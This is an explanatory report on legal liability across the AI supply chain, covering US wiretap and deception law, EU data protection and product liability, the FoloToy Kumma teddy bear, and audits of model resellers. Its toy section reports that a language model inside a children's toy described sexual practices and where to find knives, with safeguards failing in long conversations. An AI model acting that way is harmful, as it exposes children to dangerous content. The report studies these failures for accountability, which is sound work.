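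A deployer can be liable for helping its supplier wiretap only if the supplier did wiretap someone, which is why Converse won. A California court reached the same result in another retailer's case, described in Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature* (2026). The retailer's expert showed that encryption had kept the chat supplier from reading messages in transit, and the shopper had no admissible evidence to the contrary. A shop using an AI model will find it harder to use this defence, because the model can only process text in readable form.

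Federal law is more favourable to deployers. In the Illinois case, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a caller sued both the company supporting the clinics and RingCentral, whose AI transcribed and analysed the calls. She relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which lets a communications provider intercept calls in the ordinary course of its business. The judge held that this exception applied because AI analysis was central to the service RingCentral sold, and using call data to refine the AI was at least incidental to providing it. Inside Class Actions reports that Heartland was not liable for simply using the service. The federal Act also generally allows an interception if one party consents, so a business can often consent to its own supplier intercepting its calls, whereas California requires the shopper's consent too.

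If the small firm's voice supplier loses a wiretap case, both the firm and the shops could face claims for using it. At $5,000 per call, 400 calls would come to $2 million. The firm's written promise that nobody trains on the calls might help show that the firm meant no harm, but the promise would not count as the callers' consent. Unless the firm negotiated an indemnity for privacy claims, it could recover money from the supplier only up to the liability cap.

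### Broken promises under US deception law

Wiretap claims depend on consent, and a company can lose one without having lied. The FTC's power over deception covers the promise itself. In a January 2024 post, the FTC said companies that sell access to models may be liable if they break a promise not to train on customers' data, whether "directly or through workarounds". It also warned them against quietly changing their terms to allow new uses or burying the disclosure in fine print.

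The post cites a photo app as an example of a misleading omission. Its developer said the app would apply facial recognition only if users switched it on, but this was true only in some places. The small firm's claim that "nobody trains on your calls" would be similarly misleading if the supplier's promise covered only paid accounts and the firm was using a free one.

The remedy can also affect companies that did nothing wrong. The FTC has required businesses to delete models and algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. If it ordered a voice supplier to delete its model, every deployer using that model would have to find another. The deployers might get no compensation, since a contract like Anthropic's lets the supplier suspend access without liability when continuing to provide it would break the law.

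The FTC does not appear to have withdrawn the post, although in 2025 it removed several other AI posts from the same period. In any case, the post only explained how staff read the law, and the statute that bans deceptive practices has not changed. The order against Workado in August 2025 shows that the FTC's new leadership still acts on false claims about AI.

The FTC has been less willing to hold a supplier responsible for what customers do with its product. Rytr sold an AI writing tool with a feature that could turn a few words of input into a detailed customer review, with specifics the user had never supplied. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people, and that December it banned the company from selling any review-writing service. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, objected that the tool also had honest uses. He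 later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

The reversal makes it unlikely that the FTC, under its present leadership, would pursue a model developer merely because a deployer used its model to mislead people. If the small firm invents a promise about training that its supplier never made, the firm will probably answer for it alone. But Rytr does not protect a developer that breaks its own promise, and it might not protect one that wrote misleading sales material for deployers to copy. No court reviewed the decision to set the order aside, so a future commission could return to the earlier view.

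### What a European deployer must check

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board also considered how a deployer should respond if the developer used personal data unlawfully before the deployer became involved. Ireland's privacy regulator had requested the opinion. The question comes under the GDPR, although European consumer law also covers misleading claims, and Italy's regulator has applied that law to AI services.

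Under the opinion, a controller that deploys another company's model should carry out an appropriate assessment of whether the developer built it by processing personal data unlawfully. The Board's examples of what to check are where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found that the developer broke the GDPR. How thorough the check needs to be depends on the risk to the people whose data is in the model. A deployer that ignores a published finding against its supplier would have trouble arguing that its own use was lawful.

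The assessment matters most if the model still contains personal data. According to the Board, a model is not automatically anonymous because it stores numbers instead of documents. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about a person, either directly or by asking the model questions. If a model passes that test, the developer's earlier violation should not make the deployer's use of it unlawful. The deployer still has to follow the GDPR when it feeds in new personal data, such as a shopper's telephone call.

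When the small firm's customer is a shop in Europe, the shop is usually the controller and has to make the assessment. It will ask the firm, the firm will ask the developer, and the developer may send a link to a public document with few details about its data. The Board does not expect every deployer to investigate as deeply as a regulator would. A shop using an assistant to answer questions about parcels could reasonably read the developer's documentation, search for decisions against the developer and keep a dated note of both. A clinic that wants the same model to summarise patients' calls should ask for more, and consider another supplier if the developer refuses to answer.

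## The AI teddy bear and promises of safety for children

Kumma is a talking teddy bear that FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold in 2025 for $99. A child holds down a button in the bear's paw and speaks. The words go over the internet to a language model, and a speaker plays the reply. In November 2025 a consumer group found that the bear would discuss sex at length and tell a user where to find knives. OpenAI, whose model had produced most of those answers, suspended FoloToy within about a week.

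FoloToy could have checked this product by testing one bear for an hour, whereas a customer can't inspect a developer's servers to see whether the developer trained on a phone call.

### What FoloToy told parents

FoloToy promised surprisingly little about safety. The bear introduced itself by default as "your best AI friend", and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes FoloToy's marketing as presenting a friendly companion for children. But *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the annual toy-safety report of the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), found no claim on FoloToy's website that it had put robust safeguards in place (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). FoloToy didn't give an age range either, so parents mostly had to assume the bear was safe because it was a teddy bear.

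That inference is reasonable, but a misrepresentation claim usually needs a statement. FoloToy did make one specific statement, that its "parent dashboard" let parents "monitor your child's experience". PIRG found that the dashboard showed parents nothing about how a child used the bear. FoloToy controlled the dashboard, so it could not blame OpenAI for the missing information.

Curio, which makes a talking toy rocket, promised more. Its app told parents that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". PIRG found that the rocket refused to answer most questions about these subjects, but it did talk about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology. Curio's toy was safer, but its marketing carried more legal risk. A toymaker can reduce that risk by saying less, but this doesn't help parents choose a toy.

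American deception law can also cover misleading omissions. In March 2026, two US senators asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other toymakers were deceiving parents about AI toys (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026).

### How PIRG tested the bear

PIRG bought four AI toys, but one could not stay online long enough for a full test. Researchers asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They tried short exchanges first, then conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour.

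In short exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex and drugs or refer the user to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. Kumma also said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags when running on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its safeguards got much worse in long conversations, where it described sexual practices in detail and brought up ones the researchers had not mentioned.

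Owners could switch the bear to other models through a website. When it ran on Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, the bear gave an especially detailed explanation of how to light a match. Models from two developers had therefore failed in the same toy, and an injured child's family would need to know which one was running at the time.

PIRG called its results a sample because the toys gave different answers to the same question. It also accepted that a child was unlikely to ask about sex in the way its researchers did. But such a toy is meant for long conversations, and OpenAI had warned in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Both companies therefore had reason to expect the problem.

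The other toys are some evidence that the toymaker's choices matter. Curio listed OpenAI among the companies that might receive children's data, yet its rocket stayed within its limits in long conversations. The third toy, a small robot called Miko 3, retained almost nothing between questions, so its conversations had little chance to drift. PIRG could not determine which models these two toys used, so the comparison is rough. However, Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of the AI toy outputs in its own tests unsuitable for children, even though every toy had some safeguards.

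### The suspension and the return to sale

OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. According to Futurism, FoloToy told PIRG that it had paused sales of all its products and begun a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit". The pause was not a recall, so families who already owned a bear still had it.

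Kumma later returned with a new supplier. AFP reported, citing FoloToy's website, that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In March 2026 FoloToy also claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy might have opened an account under another name, used one of OpenAI's freely downloadable models, or made a false claim. OpenAI didn't explain the discrepancy.

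PIRG tested Kumma again for its November 2026 report. This time the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). But Pendley (2026) notes in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that it had become less clear which model the bear was using.

It is hard to say how much the suspension contributed to the improvement. FoloToy had also received a lot of bad publicity, and a new model and better filters could each have made a difference.

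### Signing up to build a toy

In March 2026 PIRG published a study of how toymakers get access to AI models. Its researchers applied for developer accounts at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Landymore reports that the first four asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked how the researchers intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

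The researchers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the five platforms. Each took less than 15 minutes.

They also found more than 20 toys already on sale that appeared to use OpenAI's models, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, and at least five that claimed to use Google's Gemini. Google's terms forbid developers from using Gemini in products for minors. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars anyone under 18. However, OpenAI lets toymakers build on its models.

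OpenAI replied that it has strict policies for all developers, acts against those who violate them, and runs automated classifiers to help stop people from using its services to harm minors. The study is limited because a sign-up form shows only what a company asks at the start. A company could ask nothing then and still monitor requests closely later. PIRG's simulated bears never went on sale, so the study doesn't show how quickly anyone would have caught a real one. The counts of toys are also uncertain, because a toymaker may advertise a famous model that it doesn't use.

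Still, the study shows that four of the five developers passed up an easy chance to learn which customers were making products for children. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote it, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of those customers.

### What a usage policy can do

A usage policy is a model developer's rules for how customers may use its model, and it is part of their contract. OpenAI's policy requires companies that use its models to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual or violent content. In 2025, PIRG asked OpenAI about children's products built on its models. OpenAI referred PIRG to this policy and said it offers tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not tell whether toymakers have to use them.

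The policy requires FoloToy to protect children. Breaking it would also break FoloToy's contract with OpenAI, which could then cut off FoloToy's access. The child's family, like the shopper, isn't a party to that contract, so it can't enforce the contract or collect money under it if the child gets hurt. If the family sued, the customer's indemnity could make FoloToy cover OpenAI's losses.

Suspension does have advantages. It took OpenAI about a week, whereas a European court might need years to get anything from a small company in Singapore. OpenAI didn't have to prove that the bear had injured anyone. A toy that depends on one model stops talking as soon as the developer cuts it off, including in homes where parents never saw the news. The toymaker also knows its product best, because it writes the standing instructions, chooses the filters and decides how long a conversation can last,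 while the developer sees only requests.

But OpenAI acted after PIRG published its findings, when the bear was already in people's homes. A toymaker that loses one supplier can also find another, as FoloToy did. PIRG's president argues that AI companies should not be able to "outsource something as important as child safety" to companies nobody knows anything about (Park, 2026).

The developer may also see more than this division of labour suggests. FoloToy presumably told the model in its standing instructions that it was a teddy bear talking to a child, and a developer could search for instructions like that. The developer could then require a children's filter and test the product in a few long conversations before approving it. These checks would miss some toys, because a dishonest toymaker could lie on the form or buy access elsewhere. But they would probably have caught Kumma, which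 failed without any sophisticated attack.

English negligence law gives developers a reason not to ask whether a product is for children, because they are generally less likely to be liable for a harmful use they could not foresee. A developer that asks and is told "yes" can no longer easily argue that it could not foresee such a use. Anthropic asks anyway, and it deserves some credit for that.

Retailers, unlike developers, can stop selling a toy whichever model it uses. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. The groups had found more than 50 of these toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings recommended them for children as young as three but gave an age range of 16 to 18 elsewhere on the page. Amazon first replied that its sellers must follow the law, but on 3 December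 *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that the company was removing many of the toys and introducing strict product screening. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that Walmart and Macy's had also removed products that PIRG flagged.

Retailers also know who bought each toy, so they could warn those families, as Pendley recommends. Retailer warnings would not have helped with Kumma in 2025, because FoloToy sold the bear through its own website.

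### The EU's new product liability rules

Usage policies and retailers' bans can keep a dangerous toy away from children, but they don't compensate a child whom a toy has already hurt. In the EU, strict product liability can provide that compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026.

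Directives work through national laws, which each member state has until that date to pass. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but a family generally can't enforce the Directive itself against a private company. A family's rights therefore depend on its own country's law as well as the date on the receipt.

Bears that reached the market earlier stay under the old rules, but the law can treat a product as new if a company substantially modifies it. Switching an old bear to a different model might count as a substantial modification if it created a risk that the toymaker had not assessed.

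The new rules settle an old argument by treating software as a product, including an AI system that customers reach over the internet. They also make the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the whole product defective. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to work. Kumma can't hold a conversation without a language model, so the model is very likely a component of the bear, and the company that trained the model could be liable as the component's manufacturer. A company that hosts the model might be liable too.

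A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the seller presented the product, its foreseeable use, and the particular needs of the people it is meant for. FoloToy's silence about safeguards would therefore do little to help it, because people expect a teddy bear to be safe for a small child whether or not the website says so.

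Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could often avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from a failure to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. If a toymaker sells a safe bear and later switches it to a model that makes it unsafe, the toymaker is liable for the resulting harm. Pendley, a trial lawyer, would go further and require a new safety evaluation before any such change reaches children. The toymaker would pay for the evaluation, and the model's supplier would have to cooperate. This seems sensible, because the Directive provides compensation only after a child is injured.

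The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and private data. It doesn't cover shock alone at what the bear said. For most of the conversations that PIRG recorded, a family would have no claim under these rules unless a doctor could diagnose the effect on the child. The buyer could still ask the seller for a repair, a replacement or ultimately a refund under European sales law, though the refund would be only about $99.

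### Who a family could sue

Suppose a family in Lyon buys a new talking bear in January 2027, after France has made the Directive part of its law. Their six-year-old asks the bear about matches, and it tells her where people usually keep them and how to strike one. She finds a box in the kitchen and burns her hand badly.

The family could consider several companies:

| Company | When it is liable | Likely difficulty |
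|---|---|---|
| Toymaker | It made the defective bear or sold it under its own name | It may be far away and have little money |
| Importer or EU representative | The toymaker is outside the EU | A family that ordered from abroad may not find one |
| Warehouse and shipping company | The toymaker is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | Ordinary postal services don't count |
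| Model developer | Its model was defective and made the bear defective | It will blame the design of the bear |
| Online marketplace | It appeared to be the seller and fails to name a liable company within a month | It can escape by naming one |

The family would have to prove that the bear was defective, that the child suffered an injury, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The injury is easy to show, but the family may have trouble proving what the bear said. In 2025 FoloToy gave parents no record of what its bear had said, while Curio kept transcripts for 90 days. The developer would normally have no copy of the conversation if it had a zero data retention agreement with the toymaker. The family could ask the bear the same question, but it might give a different answer, especially after an update.

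The Directive helps with this by letting a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the family has shown that its claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely for the court to presume it. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. Tests like PIRG's, done on the same bear at about the same time, would be useful evidence.

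A product is also presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Duties in the AI Act could count as such rules. The EU's new toy regulation, which requires toymakers to consider children's mental health, doesn't apply until August 2030.

The toymaker might reply that it supplied information, which is not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new Directive's introductory text also says that information is not a product. But the family could say that its complaint is about software that should have refused to answer.

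The family's argument seems stronger, because a children's toy needs a working filter in a way that a newspaper does not. The toymaker might also blame the parents for leaving matches in a drawer. But under the Directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person, and the parents would probably count as third parties to their daughter's claim.

The claim against the model developer is harder. The Directive gives a component manufacturer a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. OpenAI could argue that its model works properly for adults and that the toymaker put it in a bear without adequate filters. Curio's rocket would support that argument. The family could answer with OpenAI's warning that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, though this would help less if the child had asked only one question.

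The usage policy could also matter here, because a developer that permits toys on certain conditions has accepted that children will talk to its model. Google could point out that it prohibits such products, but it would struggle to call that use unforeseeable, since PIRG found at least five toys said to use Gemini. The "as is" clauses in developers' contracts would not affect the family's claim, because under the Directive a manufacturer can't limit its liability to an injured person by contract.

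If the court holds both companies liable, the family can collect the full amount from either. Suppose the damages are €40,000 and national law assigns 70% of the responsibility to the toymaker and 30% to the developer. The family will probably pursue the developer, which has more money. The developer pays €40,000 and can then seek €28,000 from the toymaker, but if the toymaker has closed, the developer bears the whole loss. This risk gives developers a financial reason to find out which of their customers make toys, even if negligence law discourages them from asking.

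If the toymaker pays first, it can seek €12,000 from the developer. The Directive mostly leaves claims between the companies to national law, so their contract may change that amount. If the contract validly caps the developer's liability at €5,000, the toymaker would bear the other €35,000.

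## Resellers and products that misdescribe the model they run

Parents had no way to check FoloToy's disputed claim that its teddy bear could run on GPT-5.1. If the small firm bought access to a famous model from a reseller, it would also have no way to check that it was getting that model before repeating the name to shops.

A company usually breaks the law if it says its product runs a model that it doesn't. It can usually sell another company's model under a new brand if that company agrees. Whether it can lawfully leave out where the model came from depends on who is buying and what else it told them.

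### Nova AI in Italy

ScaleUp, a company in İzmir, Turkey, sells a chatbot app called Nova AI. One Nova account gives access to models from several developers, so ScaleUp is a reseller. In 2025 the Italian Competition Authority, which enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into how ScaleUp described the app.

According to AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, Nova's website described it as a chatbot "developed on GPT-4o & Gemini", while its App Store description added Claude and DeepSeek. On the website, users could choose among five models, but only GPT-4o mini was free. Anyone who asked one of the others a question was offered a weekly or monthly subscription instead of an answer. ScaleUp didn't explain in detail which versions subscribers would get, or why they should pay for Nova when the models' developers had free chatbots of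 their own. It also failed to warn users that the models can make things up.

The authority was concerned that people couldn't tell what they were buying. It did not accuse ScaleUp of running a different model from the one a user had picked.

ScaleUp replied in its *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, the form in which it offered commitments, that some of its banners named only a few of the available models. It argued that it had therefore advertised less than it delivered, which could only hurt its own sales. That is a fair answer about the list of models, since a subscriber who expected two and got four has little to complain about, but it doesn't address the versions. "Gemini" covers models that differ widely in price and ability, so a subscriber who expects the best one and gets the cheapest has lost something even though the name was accurate.

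ScaleUp also argued that people who choose an app like Nova already know that AI makes mistakes. The authority had taken the developers' warnings as a sign that Nova could make the same mistakes. But those warnings appear in the developers' products, where a Nova user may never see them, so it makes sense to expect the reseller to warn users itself.

On 30 April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had accepted ScaleUp's commitments and closed the case without finding an infringement. It closed similar cases against two model developers, DeepSeek and Mistral, on the same basis. ScaleUp agreed to show a permanent warning in Italian by the chat window and to make clear that Nova is only a single interface to other companies' chatbots. It also promised a payment page that lists what each plan includes and explains words like "unlimited".

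None of the commitments includes refunds for existing subscribers. A subscriber who felt misled would have to bring a separate claim and could not rely on a finding of infringement.

ScaleUp may also have to answer to a second regulator, AGCOM, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act in Italy. The competition authority asked AGCOM for an opinion, but AGCOM declined to give one. It considers Nova an intermediary under that law, much like a search engine, and reserved the right to act.

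### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company, sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a model for programming. VentureBeat reported that Cursor's announcement credited the improvement to its "first continued pretraining run". The announcement didn't name an earlier model, though a specialist could have guessed that Cursor had started from one, because continued pretraining means training an existing model further.

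The earlier model was Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download. Users noticed references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on an open base model. He said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model, and that Cursor was following the licence. Dataconomy reported that Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

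Cursor soon corrected the omission. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* named Kimi K2.5 as the base. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, explained that Cursor had chosen it after testing candidates' coding knowledge, their ability to predict Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they ran.

The licence could have been a problem for Cursor. A commenter on Hacker News quoted its one unusual clause, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" on their user interface. The clause also covers derivative works, which probably include the model Cursor made by training Kimi further. Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot introduced this kind of clause with an earlier model in July 2025. Cursor was well over the revenue threshold, having announced in November 2025 that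 its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month.

Cursor had another source of permission, however. In a 20 March statement that Willison reproduces, Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models and provides tools for training them, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". A model's owner can offer a business partner different terms from those it offers the public. The companies haven't published the partnership's terms, so outsiders can't check whether Moonshot waived the attribution clause. But Moonshot is the company that would have to enforce the clause, and in the same statement it congratulated Cursor and said it was proud.

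Cursor's customers got the model whose test scores Cursor had advertised, and most of them probably cared more about the scores than about the base model. Robinson's figure of a quarter also suggests that Cursor did far more than relabel Moonshot's model. But the figure measures spending on computing, so it is weak evidence of how much of Composer 2's ability came from Moonshot.

Some customers care a great deal about where a model comes from. Suppose a software contractor has promised a bank that it uses no Chinese models. If one of its programmers had switched on Composer 2 on launch day, the contractor would have broken that promise without knowing it. The bank's code would probably have gone to Fireworks, an American company, rather than to Moonshot, but the contractor would still have been using a Chinese model.

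### The audit of unofficial resellers

A regulator or a journalist can find Nova and Cursor, but many resellers are much harder to trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't sell access in some countries, including China, and their prices are high for a student. Unofficial resellers offer the same models without the restrictions, often at a discount.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated what these resellers deliver. Most of them work at CISPA, a German information security research centre, and they first published the audit in March. They searched the published code of papers from two major AI conferences for the addresses of unofficial services, then searched GitHub for other projects using the same addresses. They found 17 services in the code of 187 academic papers. Fifteen of the services had operators with no transparent or verifiable identity,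 and four have since closed.

The researchers then tested three services closely between September and December 2025. They chose popular services with a wide range of models and called them A, E and H. They requested eight models from each service and compared the answers with those from the developers' own services. That made 24 combinations of service and model, which they call endpoints.

The paper's best-known figure, 45.83%, is the share of endpoints (11 of 24) that a fingerprint test matched to a model other than the one requested. The researchers ran the test on only three of the 17 services and say that their results don't extend to the other 14, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of the services cheat. Five of the mismatches were at service A, two at E and four at H.

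| Model requested | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5 mini | Weak match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Weak match | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek Chat | An older DeepSeek V3 | Weak match | Gemma 2 9B |
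| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat | Match | DeepSeek Chat |

Some of these mismatches look like fraud. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, but its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Its scores on hard mathematics problems fell sharply, and it also differed from the real GPT-4o mini in a separate statistical test.

In four other mismatches, the test pointed to a larger or newer model than the one requested. When the researchers requested GPT-5 mini from H, the answers looked like GPT-5's, and OpenAI charged nearly five times as much for GPT-5 as H was charging. A reseller has little reason to make that substitution unless it was getting GPT-5 very cheaply. The test may instead have confused two closely related models.

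The fingerprint match between the two endpoints offered as GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is also doubtful. GLM-4-9B is a small, old model, yet the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect a much larger gap. The fingerprint is reasonable evidence that the endpoints differed from the real GPT-5 in some way, but it only weakly indicates which model they ran.

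The paper also compared Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash service with three resellers. On questions from American medical licensing exams, Google's service got 83.82% right, while the resellers averaged about 37%. The largest gap was 47.21 percentage points. On a legal reasoning test, the resellers scored 40 to 43 points lower than Google. But all three passed the fingerprint test for this model, so the biggest drop in quality came from endpoints that were probably running the right model. The researchers suspect that the resellers cut costs by turning off or limiting the model's "thinking", the reasoning it does before answering. If so, the resellers named the model accurately but gave customers a much worse service than Google would have.

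The gaps elsewhere were smaller. On mathematics and science questions, service E averaged 2.64 points below the developers' own services, compared with 6.46 for H and 9.81 for A. More expensive endpoints were no closer to the originals than cheaper ones.

Even a reseller that runs the right model can cause the small firm trouble, because every message passes through the reseller's server and the developer's promise not to train on customers' data doesn't bind the reseller. If the firm told shops "OpenAI does not train on your messages", the statement could be true even if the reseller kept copies of those messages.

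### How outsiders test for a substitute

Asking a model its name is a poor test because whoever runs it can instruct it to give any name. Researchers have developed better methods, which need different kinds of access.

A tester can send the same questions many times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then check whether the answers differ more than chance would explain. One method is to pool the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and measure the difference between the groups each time. If the difference between the two original sets is larger than 95% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the service and the trusted copy behave differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's Model Equality Testing (MET) works roughly like this. In the audit, MET detected a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. The test can't show whether the cause is a different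 model or a different setting.

*Token probabilities.* A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Some services report these probabilities, but many don't. The probabilities contain much more information than the text alone, so a tester who compares them with the genuine model's needs fewer requests. However, honest hosts get slightly different probabilities from the same model because they use different chips and software.

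To fingerprint a model, the tester asks it a fixed set of questions that different models tend to answer differently, then looks for the closest match in a library of known models. Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap with a library of 60 models. If the substitute model isn't in the library, the program can still wrongly return the closest match.

*Secure hardware.* Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's owner can't alter without detection. The chip can sign a statement identifying the exact software and model inside, and the customer can check the signature. This could give much firmer proof than studying the model's answers. But it works only if the host is willing to install the hardware and the developer publishes something to check the model against, so it is little help against a reseller that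 wants to hide which model it runs.

In 2025 Cai and colleagues compared these approaches in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and concluded that software-only tests were unreliable. Tests on text needed many requests and missed subtle substitutes, such as a compressed copy of the same model. Tests on token probabilities were unreliable because those probabilities ordinarily vary between systems, even when providers are honest about the model they run. The researchers recommended secure hardware instead.

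Zhang and colleagues measured their tools' error rates on six endpoints they set up with known models. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. MET's rates were 4.67% and 18.67%. With a 3% false alarm rate, LLMmap would average fewer than one false alarm in 24 tests, so chance alone can't explain 11 mismatches. But the trial covered only three kinds of substitution, all complete replacements of the model, and every substitute was already in the library.

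### The API-TAIL results

A reseller cheating carefully would use a different model for only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this that needs only the text of the answers, but the tester must have a copy of the model the reseller claims to run.

The tester runs each answer through the genuine model to get the probability *p* it assigns to each token. A token's surprise is −log *p*, which is higher for less likely tokens. The test adds up the surprise over the whole answer, subtracts the total expected for text the model generates itself, and divides by the standard deviation. A score above 3 means the genuine model would very rarely have written that answer.

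Honest hosts complicate this because they choose their own settings. Raising the temperature, for example, makes a model pick less likely words more often, so every answer becomes more surprising. A change in settings tends to shift all the answers together, and API-TAIL removes most of this shift by first finding the temperature that best fits the whole batch. Answers from a different model still stand out individually. The tester counts the answers that score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold based on 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For short answers from one of the models tested, the test flagged a batch of 200 if more than seven were unusual.

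Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest endpoints running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, two models that anyone can download. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated cheating by mixing in real answers from other models. The table gives the share of 200-request tests that caught a host replacing 10% of its answers.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
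|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

API-TAIL clearly improves on the methods that Cai and colleagues criticised. On the short answers, with the same allowance for honest settings, MET caught none of the 10% substitutions. Each API-TAIL test costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes up to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

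The test still has serious gaps. When answers were long, it almost never caught a host substituting the previous Qwen version from the developer's platform, even if the host replaced a quarter of the answers and the tester sent 400 requests. It also flagged an honest host that openly adds its own standing instructions to every request, in 79% of tests on short answers and 99% on long ones. Outsiders can't use it to check GPT or Claude, the famous models that resellers have most reason to fake, because only OpenAI and Anthropic can supply a copy to compare against.

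### Whether a test result could support a legal claim

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that something is more likely than not. Whether a flag from a test with a 3% false-alarm rate meets that standard depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints run a substitute model. A test with LLMmap's error rates would flag about 48 of those 50, along with about 29 of the 950 that run the advertised model, so more than a third of the flags would be false alarms.

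A second kind of test would help. If MET's errors were independent of LLMmap's, about 39 of the dishonest endpoints and only one of the honest ones would fail both. But the errors probably overlap, since an unusual but honest setting can make an endpoint fail both tests. Repeating one test has the same weakness, because the honest host with its own standing instructions would fail API-TAIL almost every time.

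An American federal judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence considers, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and whether its error rate is known. Fingerprint tests do reasonably well on both points. The reseller's expert would then say that the reseller had changed a setting and never replaced the model. Zhang and colleagues say a fingerprint supports a conclusion about which model is running but doesn't prove it or show what the operator intended.

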